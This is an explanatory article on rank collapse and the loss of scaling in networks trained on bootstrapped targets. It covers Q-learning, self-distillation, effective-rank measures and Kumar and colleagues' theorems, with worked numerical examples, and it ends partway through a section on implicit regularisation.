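# Rank collapse and the loss of scaling in models trained on their own outputs

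## What it means for a model to learn from its own predictions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers step by step until the network's outputs come close to a set of targets. In most of machine learning, the targets come from outside the network. A photo classifier is trained to output the label that a person gave to the photo, and a language model is trained to output the word that came next in a text somebody wrote. This is supervised learning in a broad sense, and its targets stay the same whatever the network outputs during training.

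Some methods compute part of the training target using a current or slightly earlier version of the network they are training. This is called bootstrapping, and it is unrelated to the statistical term for resampling a dataset. Q-learning, a standard way of teaching a program to act, uses bootstrapping, and several fast image generators are trained this way too.

The distinction between fixed and bootstrapped targets seems to affect what happens when networks grow. With fixed targets, larger networks usually do better. The blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* lists predicting the next word and removing noise from images among the training objectives that have kept working up to billions of parameters. Results with bootstrapped targets are less consistent. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) enlarged a network trained by Q-learning on simulated robot tasks, and in one case the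 average success rate fell from 46% to 6%. Loss of scaling means that performance stops improving or gets worse as models trained in the same way get larger.

One explanation for the loss of scaling is rank collapse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a network's internal features shrink to a few directions as bootstrapped training goes on. Understanding this result, and why it might matter for model size, requires knowing how Q-learning makes its targets and what the features are.

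### Q-learning in one transition

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent, a program that chooses actions. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. These four items make up one transition. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, but later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Q-function, Q(s, a), predicts the total discounted future reward after the agent takes action a in state s. An agent with an accurate Q-function can act well by picking the action with the highest value.

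But nobody supplies the right values. The data hold single rewards and no long-run totals, so Q-learning fills the gap with the network's own estimate. Suppose that a transition brings a reward of 1, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the network's estimate for the best action in the next state is 5. The target for the original state and action is then

1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

If the network currently predicts 4.2, training pushes the prediction up towards 5.5. Only 1 of that 5.5 is the outside signal, the part of a target that comes from data. The other 4.5 comes from the network. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Kumar and colleagues used for Atari games, the network's share rises to 4.95 out of 5.95.

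An error in the predicted value of the next state carries over into the target. If the correct value was 3 and not 5, the target should have been 3.7, and the network has learned from a number that is 1.8 too high. The target consists of the reward alone only on the last step of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), since there is no next state to estimate. Correct values have to spread backward from that step to earlier ones.

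Training minimises the squared difference between target and prediction, averaged over many transitions:

loss = ( r + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The small minus sign on the first Q marks a second network. If a single network computed both the prediction and the target, an update that raised Q(s, a) could also raise the estimate inside the target, so the target would move as the network trained toward it. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), therefore computed the targets with a delayed copy, the target network, which they periodically overwrote with the current weights. Their system, the deep Q-network or DQN, showed that bootstrapping can work very well. It learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and on 29 of them it passed 75% of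 a professional tester's score. Other implementations update the copy continuously, mixing in a small fraction of the new weights each time.

The delayed copy also makes the procedure easier to analyse. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, each period between two refreshes amounts to one round of an older method, fitted Q-iteration. Within a round the targets are fixed, so the network is trained on an ordinary supervised problem. The copy is then refreshed, and the next round's targets are computed from the network trained in the previous one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an exercise on why this reduces the problem of moving targets without eliminating it. The targets now change only at each refresh, but they still depend partly on the network's own predictions.

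### Waiting for the real outcome

One way to avoid bootstrapping is to wait until the episode ends and use the Monte Carlo return as the target. This return is the reward the agent actually collected from a given moment to the end of the episode, so it contains no estimates.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares the two kinds of target using the example of a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, the driver predicts another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck on a narrow road and predicts 10 more. He gets home 23 minutes after leaving the highway, so the Monte Carlo target for the moment he left it is 23. The bootstrapped target is 20, the ten minutes that had passed plus the ten he then predicted. It was available 13 minutes sooner, but it was 3 minutes too low because the second prediction was too low. Monte Carlo targets are noisy because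 they depend heavily on chance events, such as getting stuck behind the truck. Bootstrapped targets remove some of this noise but add any error in the current estimates.

Besides speed, bootstrapping has the advantage that the data need not come from good behaviour. A Monte Carlo return measures the outcome of the behaviour that produced the data, whereas the Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent did at the time. Q-learning can therefore improve on old or mediocre recordings, and it can even learn from a fixed dataset with no new interaction, which is called offline reinforcement learning. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that this matters in practice because fresh trials are easy to collect in a board game, but a physical robot would need months to gather as many as a language model uses. The same post identifies bias in the targets as the drawback.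 A language model is trained to predict the actual next word in a text, while a bootstrapped target contains the network's own errors.

To test whether bootstrapping is causing a problem, researchers can also replace the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, keep the network and data the same, and see whether the problem goes away.

### Three loops with different supplies of data

"Self-trained" can describe at least three arrangements, which differ most in how real data enter training. Results from one do not necessarily hold for another.

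In Q-learning, the model makes its own value targets. Every target contains some outside signal, because it includes a reward and the data determine which next state the network evaluates. That signal can be tiny, because many tasks give no reward until the end. When a step's reward is zero, the target is just the network's own estimate of the next state's value, slightly reduced by the discount.

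Few-step image generators make training targets out of intermediate predictions. They produce a picture in one or a few network evaluations, while the diffusion and flow-matching models they build on take dozens or hundreds of small steps from random noise. *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* (Frans, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) trains a single network to take steps of any size. For the smallest steps, the target comes from a real image. For a larger step, the network first takes two steps of half the size, and their combined result becomes the target for the single larger step. About three quarters of each training batch uses targets from real images, and one quarter uses targets the network made itself.

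Outside signal therefore reaches every batch, but it doesn't enter every target as a reward would, because each target comes either from a real image or from the network. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes the real-image part of the loss as an anchor and the self-made part as spreading the ability from short steps to longer ones. The full step from noise to image is seven doublings from the smallest step of 1/128, and its target never comes directly from a real image. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) warns that such a model may drift if it learns from inaccurate self-made targets, especially early in training.

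Whole models can also be trained on the outputs of earlier models. A first model learns from real data and produces text or images. A second model learns from a dataset that includes those samples, a third from one that includes the second's, and so on. The targets are fixed within each training run, as in any supervised problem, and outputs become training data only between runs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the degradation that can follow "model collapse". Rare cases drop out first, and later the output may narrow until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

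Whoever assembles the datasets decides how much real data enters this loop. Shumailov and colleagues describe each new dataset as a mixture of the newest model's samples, the previous generation's data and the original data. When they retrained a small language model over several generations, performance got worse if they kept no original text after the start, but only slightly worse if they brought back a random 10% of it each generation. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) sorts such schemes into "data cycles", ranging from one in which each model trains only on its predecessor's samples to an expanding dataset that can take in fresh data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse did not occur when new samples were added to the old data instead of replacing it. According to the review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse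 is inevitable when real data is used only to train the first model.

Model collapse is measured in a model's outputs and rank collapse in the numbers inside it, so evidence of one is not yet evidence of the other.

### Features and the last layer

A deep network processes its input in layers. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the features. In the Atari networks of Kumar and colleagues there are 512 of them, so by that point the network has turned a stack of game screens into a list of 512 numbers. The output layer does something very simple with the list. It multiplies each feature φ by a weight w and adds up the results:

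Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₅₁₂φ₅₁₂

A network with one output per action, such as DQN, has a separate set of final-layer weights for each action. All the complicated computation happens before this layer. If two situations have the same features when they reach it, they get the same value for a given action, whatever the weights.

A network with only two features shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that three states have the features (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The second feature is always twice the first, so the two vary along a single direction. Any choice of output weights then gives the three states values in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The network can fit targets of 2, 4 and 6, but it cannot fit targets of 5.5, 1 and 4 until the earlier layers change.

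A feature matrix is a table of the features of many inputs, with one row per input. Its effective rank is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the rows. Rank collapse is a steep drop in effective rank during training.

### The explanation in three premises

With these pieces in place, the rank-collapse explanation for the loss of scaling comes to three claims:

1. Self-made targets lower the rank of the features.
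2. Low rank harms performance.
3. The effect is worse in larger models.

Kumar and colleagues argued that combining bootstrapping with gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, lowers a network's rank, and they linked the lower rank to falling scores. Frans and colleagues noted that the benefit of larger models had been less clear in bootstrapped methods than elsewhere, citing Kumar and colleagues among others. They suggested that the common problems with these methods resemble rank collapse, in which retraining on self-generated outputs limits what a model can express. But Kumar and colleagues varied the number of training steps and the amount of data in their experiments, and kept the Atari network at 512 hidden units. Their results bear on whether bootstrapping lowers rank and whether low rank hurts performance, but they don't show that larger networks suffer more.

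That claim does not follow from the other two. Suppose bootstrapping lowers the rank of two networks, one with 512 features and one with 2,048, and both perform worse as a result. If the small one ends up with 50 directions and the large one with 200, the large one should still perform better. If both end up with 50, the extra features don't help, and performance levels off as networks grow. For the large network to do worse than the small one, it would have to end up with fewer directions, or be hurt more by having the same number. Showing a decline therefore takes different evidence from showing a plateau, and people who say Q-learning is "failing to scale" may mean either.

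*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions that bootstrapped networks lose effective rank and that larger networks diverge more often, but it does not derive one from the other. Worse performance in larger networks is also not, by itself, evidence of rank collapse. Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results of their large networks to attention, the mechanism by which a network decides how much weight to give each part of its input. The larger networks put nearly all the weight on a few parts.

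## What effective rank measures and what it leaves out

The features of a trained network almost never line up as exactly as they do in the three states (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). If the third state were (3, 6.01), the second feature would no longer be exactly twice the first, and the exact rank of the matrix (its number of independent directions) would rise from 1 to 2, although the network had barely changed. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which takes the size of each direction into account.

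### Singular values

The sizes come from the singular values of the feature matrix. Each row of the matrix is a point in space, with one coordinate per feature. The first singular value belongs to the line through the origin that fits the points best. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared distances of the points along that line, measured from the origin. The second singular value comes from the same calculation for the best line at right angles to the first, and so on until no directions are left.

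The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on one line through the origin, so the matrix with these points as rows has singular values of about 8.4 and 0. Changing the third point to (3, 6.01) raises the second singular value to about 0.003. The exact rank counts every singular value above zero, however small, so it rises from 1 to 2.

These distances are measured from the origin, not from the average point. A component that all inputs share therefore counts as a direction, and can even be the largest one, although it doesn't help distinguish the inputs.

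### From singular values to a single number

Kumar and colleagues sort the singular values σ from largest to smallest. Their effective rank is the smallest k for which the top k values make up at least 99% of the total:

(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

Two hypothetical networks have five features each. In the first, the singular values of the feature matrix are all 20. The top four make up only 80% of the total, so the effective rank is 5. In the second, the singular values are 90, 6, 3.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The top two make up 96% of the total and the top three make up 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3. Both matrices have an exact rank of 5.

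A second measure, which *OpticalRec* (2026) traces to work by Roy and Vetterli in 2007, needs no cutoff. It divides each singular value by the total to get a share p, and then computes

effective rank = exp( −Σ p log p )

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is higher when they are more even. Its exponential can be read as a number of directions, because it equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The even list gets 5 again, but the steep one gets only 1.5.

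Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, count the singular values above a fixed cutoff, which was 0.01 in their Atari experiments. They first divide the matrix by the square root of the number of inputs, so that a larger sample alone does not raise the count. But they don't divide by the overall size of the singular values, because they also want to detect when all the features shrink towards zero. The other two measures don't change if every direction shrinks at the same rate.

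Another variant applies the 99% rule to the squares of the singular values, which gives the large ones more weight. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, but describes any choice of threshold as arbitrary and also reports measures that don't need one. The table compares the results, and its last column uses the even list divided by 10,000.

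| Measure | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 90, 6, 3.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Five values of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 99% of the sum | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Entropy-based | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Count above 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 99% of the sum of squares | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The disagreement can be much larger in a network of realistic size. Suppose a matrix of 512 features has one singular value of 100 and 511 singular values of 0.1. The 99% rule gives 497, because the small values together make up a third of the total. The entropy-based measure gives about 16, and the rule applied to squared values gives 1.

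Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Plasticine* (2025) calls the 99% measure "stable rank", but *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) uses that term for the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Batch size also limits the measured rank, since a matrix cannot have more independent directions than rows. A batch of 256 inputs can show at most 256 directions, even in a network with 512 features. A fall from 300 to 50 during one training run is therefore informative if the method stays the same, but a 50 in one paper may not be comparable to a 100 in another.

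### What a small direction costs

A network with full exact rank and low effective rank can in principle still use all its directions, because the output weights can grow large enough to make up for small singular values. Reaching those weights by training is difficult. If the features stay fixed and plain gradient descent adjusts only the output weights, the error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of that direction's singular value. In the steep list, the first singular value is 300 times the fourth, so learning is 90,000 times slower along the fourth direction than along the first, and a training run of ordinary length leaves the fourth practically unused.

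Effective rank therefore gives some indication of which targets a network can fit quickly by changing its last layer. It does not measure whether the large directions are useful, so three of the right directions may be enough where fifty others would not be.

### When one direction is enough

*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney et al., 2019) describes the extreme case, a network with a single feature that equals the correct value of each state under the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions). With an output weight of 1, this network predicts every value perfectly, even though its feature matrix has rank 1.

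So low rank is not harmful in itself. But Bellemare and colleagues consider this representation unsatisfying because it serves only one policy. They judge features by the largest error the features produce across the value functions of all policies.

In Q-learning the targets keep changing, so features that fit the current targets may not fit later ones. A single feature with the values 2, 4 and 6 for three states is ideal as long as those are the correct values. If a new reward changes the targets to 5.5, 1 and 4, the best the network can do by changing its output weight is to predict about 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, which gives the lowest value to the state that should have the highest. Low rank is a handicap for later targets, and its severity depends on how easily the earlier layers can still adapt.

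The same construction works with several actions. If each action has its own output weights, one feature per action is enough to represent the correct Q-function exactly. Kumar and colleagues make a related distinction between the rank of the network's features and the rank of the table of correct Q-values, which has a row for each state and a column for each action. They mention earlier work that found a low rank preferable for this table. The table's rank depends on the task and cannot exceed the number of actions.

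In supervised learning, some loss of rank can help. A network that gives two photos of the same cat nearly the same features has discarded differences that don't matter for the label. Kumar and colleagues accept that falling rank is usually beneficial there, but argue that bootstrapping lowers it too much. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) summarises work by Huh and colleagues in which deep networks tended towards low-rank solutions that often generalised well on natural data.

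But lower effective rank is not always better in supervised learning either. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) compared image classifiers by the effective rank of their average outputs for each class. Classifiers with lower rank generally performed worse on new images. Yet the solutions that generalised best had a low rank, about one less than the number of classes, and randomly initialised networks could have a high rank and still generalise poorly. A classifier needs enough directions to keep its classes well apart, and more may not help. In Q-learning it is harder to say how many are enough, because the network also needs to be able to fit targets that don't exist yet.

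### Dormant neurons

Several other failures, including dormant neurons, look like rank collapse or share its name. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call a neuron dormant if its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, a dormant neuron outputs zero for every input.

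A dormant neuron in the last hidden layer adds a column of zeros to the feature matrix. If 400 of 512 neurons are dormant, the rank cannot exceed 112. If only 100 are dormant, the effective rank can still be above 400, provided the other 412 point in evenly weighted directions. Rank can also collapse without any dormant neurons. In the example with (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), both neurons are active, but the second duplicates the first at twice the scale. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) treats duplicate and dead units as two separate problems.

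The two problems sometimes occur together. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) attributes the late fall in rank in some of its Q-networks to dead neurons. Those networks used ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input. Networks with tanh, a smooth alternative, did not suffer a similar collapse.

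Neurons can go dormant without bootstrapping, though. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell, but when they kept reshuffling the labels, it rose, so changing targets were enough to cause dormancy. Removing dormant neurons from a Q-learning agent during training didn't change its performance, so those neurons were no longer contributing to it. Their dormancy may still have limited what the network could learn later.

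### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to fit new targets, so testing for the loss requires giving it new targets to fit. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) paused training every 5,000 steps, copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions. The higher the remaining error, the more plasticity the network had lost. Effective rank is at most a proxy for plasticity, because it describes the network's features at one moment, not how readily they can change.

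Feature rank is an unreliable proxy for plasticity. Across 128 Q-learning agents on simple image tasks, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that higher feature rank went with more plasticity under some reward structures and less under others, and that the correlations were weak.

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, separated rank from plasticity more directly. They trained networks on 1,280 images of handwritten digits and periodically shuffled the labels. With tanh activations, the rank fell but the networks went on fitting each new set of labels. This result depends on the task, since the tanh networks did lose plasticity on the full set of digits. With leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets a little of each negative input through, they added the penalty that Kumar and colleagues had designed to keep the rank up.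 Between the fifth and tenth set of labels, the error rose even though the rank was rising too, so plasticity declined despite the higher rank.

Low rank may still contribute to the problem in some networks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that dead units, falling effective rank and worsening performance appeared together in supervised training on a sequence of tasks. That training involved no bootstrapping, so finding all three in a Q-network would not show that bootstrapping caused them.

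### Failures of attention

The weights that an attention layer gives to the parts of its input add up to 1, so they have an entropy, as the shares of the singular values do. This entropy is low when nearly all the weight falls on a few parts, as in the large networks of Dong, Hung and colleagues. But it measures how widely the attention weight is spread, not how varied the network's features are. If the network concentrates on a different part for each input, attention entropy is low, but the features can still be diverse. If the layer weights all parts equally, entropy is at its maximum, but the layer computes the same average for every part, so its output has rank 1. Networks without attention, such as DQN, can also have low-rank features.

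That averaging explains a different result, also called rank collapse. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied transformers, the networks behind most language models, after removing everything but the attention layers. They proved that the outputs for different parts of an input become identical as the number of layers grows, provided that the weights are not too large. Each layer roughly cubes the remaining difference, so, ignoring a constant factor, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two.

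In this result, the rank falls from layer to layer within a single pass through the network, not over the course of training. The proof therefore involves no training targets, and the result has nothing to do with bootstrapping. The rows of the matrix are the parts of one input, such as the words of a sentence, rather than separate inputs. Ordinary transformers largely avoid the problem through skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

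### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data, as when an image generator trained on many breeds of dog draws only one. Unlike model collapse, it can happen to a single model trained once on real data.

Mode collapse concerns the outputs, so it can occur even when the features have high rank, because later layers can map very different features to nearly the same picture. Low rank doesn't guarantee mode collapse either, since later layers can turn different positions along one direction into quite different pictures. The two may still be causally linked in some models. *Mode Collapse Emerges from Low-Rank Biases in the Learning Dynamics* argues that training favours low-rank solutions in certain generative models, including flow-matching ones, and that this can make them lose part of the distribution they should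 learn. That analysis concerns the rank of the gradient, the matrix of changes that training makes to the weights, rather than the rank of the features.

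## Why repeated fitting to one's own predictions can remove directions

If a model fitted its own predictions exactly, retraining it on them would change nothing. Directions can disappear only because each fit is slightly off, with larger errors in some directions than in others. One imperfect fit does little harm, but the errors compound when each round's targets come from the previous round's fit.

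### Self-distillation

The simplest case is self-distillation, which uses no rewards. A researcher trains a model on labelled data, trains a new model of the same design on the first one's predictions, and repeats. Only the first round uses real labels. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this loop for kernel regression, which predicts the value of an input from the values of similar inputs. A function called the kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression is much easier to analyse than a neural network, and very wide networks behave approximately like it during training.

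Suppose two inputs have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 1 to themselves. Any pair of values for them can be written as an average plus or minus an offset. For example, the values 2 and 0 have an average of 1 and an offset of 1. The average and the offset are the two directions of the problem. Changing the average moves both values by the same amount, while changing the offset moves them by opposite amounts. Each direction has a strength d, which is 1 + 0.98 = 1.98 for the average and 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 for the offset. If the similarity is the dot product of the inputs' features, these strengths are the squared singular values of the feature matrix.

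Training weighs the error against a penalty on complicated functions. With a penalty of size c, the fit multiplies the target in each direction by

a = d / (d + c)

With c = 0.02, the factor a is 0.99 for the average and 0.5 for the offset, so a single fit to the values 2 and 0 gives about 1.49 and 0.49. The penalty pulls the predictions for two similar inputs closer together, which helps if the difference between their labels was mostly noise.

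The next round fits to 1.49 and 0.49, and shrinks the average and the offset again. After k rounds, each direction keeps a fraction aᵏ of its original size, where a is the fraction it keeps in one round. After ten rounds the average is still 0.904, but the offset is down to 0.001, so the model predicts about 0.905 for one input and 0.903 for the other. The average is now 926 times the offset, and this ratio nearly doubles with each further round, without limit. By the 99% rule for effective rank, applied to the average and the offset, the rank falls from 2 to 1 in the seventh round.

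Keeping c fixed is a simplification. Mobahi and colleagues instead fixed the training error allowed in each fit. As the targets shrink, the allowed error becomes larger relative to them, so they shrink faster. Eventually the allowed error is as large as the targets, and the best solution is zero everywhere, in that round and every later one. Mobahi and colleagues proved that before this point, the gap between strong and weak directions widens at least exponentially over a guaranteed number of rounds.

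Some of this shrinking can be useful. When Mobahi and colleagues self-distilled image classifiers for more than ten rounds, accuracy on the original training labels fell, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on new images rose at first because the early rounds removed some overfitting, then declined as later rounds removed distinctions needed for correct classification.

### The recursion for Q-learning

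Kumar and colleagues applied the same analysis to fitted Q-iteration, treating each round as a kernel regression. Let Qₖ be the list of predicted values for the state-action pairs in the dataset after k rounds, and let R be the list of their rewards. The matrix P describes the transitions: PQₖ lists, for each pair, the expected value of the pair that follows it. The targets are then R + γPQₖ. Fitting them multiplies each direction by its own factor a, and the matrix A stands for this whole operation. One round of Q-learning is therefore

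Qₖ₊₁ = A(R + γPQₖ)

Self-distillation would be just Qₖ₊₁ = AQₖ. Q-learning adds the reward in every round, and the transitions can mix the directions. Starting from Q₀ = 0, the first three rounds give

Q₁ = AR

Q₂ = A(R + γPAR)

Q₃ = A(R + γPAR + γPAγPAR)

With S as shorthand for γPA, and I for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the pattern is

Qₖ = AMₖR, where Mₖ = I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹

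Each term adds rewards from one step further ahead. An immediate reward goes through one fit, but a reward ten steps away goes through eleven and shrinks each time.

Suppose the two inputs from before are states, and each state always leads back to itself, so P is the identity. One state gives a reward of 2 at every step and the other gives 0, so the rewards have an average of 1 and an offset of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct values are 200 and 0, so the average and the offset should both be 100. In each direction, one round of Q-learning changes the current estimate q to a(1 + 0.99q).

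| Rounds | Average | Offset | Ratio in Q-learning | Ratio in self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 926 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 0.99 | 43.5 | about 5 × 10²⁹ |
| No limit | 49.7 | 0.99 | 50.2 | grows without limit |

In Q-learning the offset never disappears, because the reward renews it in every round, but it settles at 0.99 instead of 100. The network then predicts 50.7 for the state worth 200 and 48.8 for the state worth 0. This ranking is still correct, but a little noise could reverse it.

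A single fit to the correct values, with the same kernel and penalty, would give 149 and 49. That fit is also inaccurate, but its average is only twice its offset, whereas bootstrapping makes the average 50 times the offset.

### How much outside signal is enough

Self-distillation and Q-learning differ in how much outside signal each round contains. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) varies this amount in self-distillation by making each target after the first round a weighted average, with weight α on the original label and 1 − α on the previous model's prediction. The paper proves that for any fixed α above zero, repeated rounds converge to the result of one ordinary fit to the original labels, with the penalty c replaced by c/α. With α = 0, the predictions shrink to zero.

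The two-state example has the same form. The reward of 2 is 1% of the correct value of 200, and the network's own prediction makes up the other 99% of the target. So α is 1 − γ, or 0.01, and repeating Q-learning indefinitely gives the same result as fitting once to the correct values with 100 times the penalty. The table shows how much of the correct value remains in each direction for different shares of outside signal.

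| Outside share α | Equivalent penalty | Average kept | Offset kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 4c | 96% | 20% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 10c | 91% | 9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100c | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 0 | no finite equivalent | 0% | 0% | grows without limit |

In this model, any steady outside signal, however small, prevents total collapse. But a small signal still leaves a large error, which is worst in the directions that were weak to begin with. Borup and Andersen showed the effect of such a signal by repeatedly fitting a curve to eleven noisy points from a sine curve. When they used no original labels after the first round, the fit improved at first and then flattened towards zero. It nearly stopped changing after six rounds when the labels made up a quarter of each target.

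Lowering the discount factor in Q-learning would raise the outside share, but it would also change the task by giving later rewards less weight.

How much the values shrink also depends on where the outside signal enters. In the two-state example, the reward arrives at every step. Many tasks give a single reward at the end, so the value of an early state depends on a long chain of predictions. Suppose, for simplicity, that every fit multiplies all values by 0.99. The estimate 50 steps before the reward then reflects 51 fits and is about 40% too low. With a factor of 0.5, the estimate nine steps before the reward is only about a thousandth of the correct value. Values shrink by aᵏ, as in self-distillation, but here k grows with distance from the reward instead of the number of rounds. More training doesn't remove this error, because it is part of the solution to which the recursion converges.

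### What the theorem covers

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 covers transitions other than the identity. It assumes that S is a normal matrix, meaning that the directions it scales independently are at right angles to one another. For any two directions that S scales by different amounts, the weaker direction of Mₖ keeps shrinking relative to the stronger one along an infinite sequence of rounds. The effective rank of Mₖ therefore never rises from one round in the sequence to the next. If S is also positive semi-definite (it never flips or rotates a direction), this holds in every round, as in the two-state example. Otherwise, the effective rank can rise temporarily between rounds of the sequence.

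The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset and a fixed policy. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over actions, so its policy, and with it P, can change from round to round. The normality assumption is restrictive too. The corridor's transition matrix, for example, is not normal, because its states lead only forward. Kumar and colleagues address this with a version of the theorem that holds for almost all matrices and defines effective rank by eigenvalues instead of singular values. In the Atari and grid-maze runs where they calculated both measures for the features, the two changed in nearly the same way.

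A larger gap in the argument is that an effective rank that never rises need not collapse. In the two-state example, the singular values of Mₖ approach 50.3 and 2.0. The larger one makes up only 96% of the total, so the effective rank stays at 2 under the 99% rule. If S is positive semi-definite and scales no direction by more than 0.99, all singular values of Mₖ lie between 1 and 100. With 512 such values, the effective rank cannot be lower than 255. Kumar and colleagues measured ranks of 20 to 100 in their Atari networks, so most of that fall would need another cause.

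The matrix Mₖ turns rewards into values and is not the feature matrix. Kernel regression uses the same kernel, and so effectively the same features, in every round, which means the rank of the features cannot change. Repeated fitting instead changes how well the predicted values preserve different patterns of reward. Kumar and colleagues treat the feature matrix as the practical counterpart of the matrices in the theorem, and they support that link with experiments rather than a proof.

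The argument also does not include network size as a variable. The matrices have one row for each state-action pair in the data, and the network enters only through the kernel and the penalty. A larger network could change both, making the weak directions weaker or stronger, but the theorem does not imply either outcome. It supports the claim that bootstrapping favours strong directions, but does not show whether larger models are affected more.

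### Features that can change

To study features that do change, Kumar and colleagues used deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions between them. The whole network therefore computes a linear function of its input, but training is still complicated because the layers' weight matrices are multiplied together.

Within a single round of fitting, large singular values of the feature weights change faster than small ones. In a network with N layers, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to

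σ^(2 − 2/(N − 1))

multiplied by how strongly the current error pushes on its direction. With four layers the exponent is 4/3. If the error pushes equally hard on two directions and one singular value is eight times the other, the larger one grows 16 times as fast. The gap widens and the effective rank tends to fall. The derivation assumes very small training steps and layers that start out balanced, with matching singular values in all layers but the last.

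The same thing happens with fixed targets, but with bootstrapping, each round starts from targets that the previous round produced. To analyse this part, Kumar and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a simpler rule in which each round minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the effective rank. Suppose there are no rewards and every state leads to itself. Copying the old weights would then fit the new targets perfectly and keep the rank the same. But a solution with a lower rank and a small error can have a lower total of error and penalty, so the rank falls, and the next round starts from the lower rank.

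With rewards and real transitions, the new targets may need more directions than the old predictions did. If the increase in round j is at most cⱼ, and λⱼ is the strength of the rank penalty, then

rank after k rounds ≤ starting rank + sum of cⱼ − sum of (fitting error in round j) / λⱼ

The rank has to fall only if the last sum exceeds the one before it, and the assumptions don't determine whether it does. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that cⱼ can be positive. Their Theorem 4.2 covers the special case in which the targets are very close to the previous predictions, as they are when training has nearly converged. The increase is then zero, and the rank falls in that round if any fitting error remains. They also estimated the effect of the transitions, without the rewards, in the Atari game Seaquest. This effect mostly lowered the rank in one pair of runs and was small or positive in the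 other.

This analysis is closer to a real network than the kernel model, but it assumes a preference for low rank rather than deriving one for the full training process. Given that preference, it shows how bootstrapping can carry a loss of rank from one round to the next. The exponent rises with depth, from 4/3 with four layers to about 1.8 with ten. That might make deeper networks lose rank faster, but the same exponent applies to supervised training, where deeper networks often do better. Width only limits the number of directions in this analysis.

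### Noise that aligns successive features

Noise in training can also make the features of successive states alike. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, traced this effect to the random batches in gradient descent. A network with more weights than data points can fit the same targets with many settings of its weights. The noise keeps moving the network among these settings and favours some over others. The result is an implicit regulariser, a quantity that training tends to reduce even though it isn't in the loss.

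In supervised learning with noisy labels, the implicit regulariser measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the weights. Reducing it tends to help. Bootstrapping adds a second term. If only the last layer is considered and the noise takes its simplest form, the quantity is

sum of ‖φ‖² − γ · sum of φ · φ′

where φ stands for the features of a state-action pair in the data and φ′ for those of the pair that follows it. The minus sign means that training can lower this quantity by making successive features more similar, or by making them longer in the same direction.

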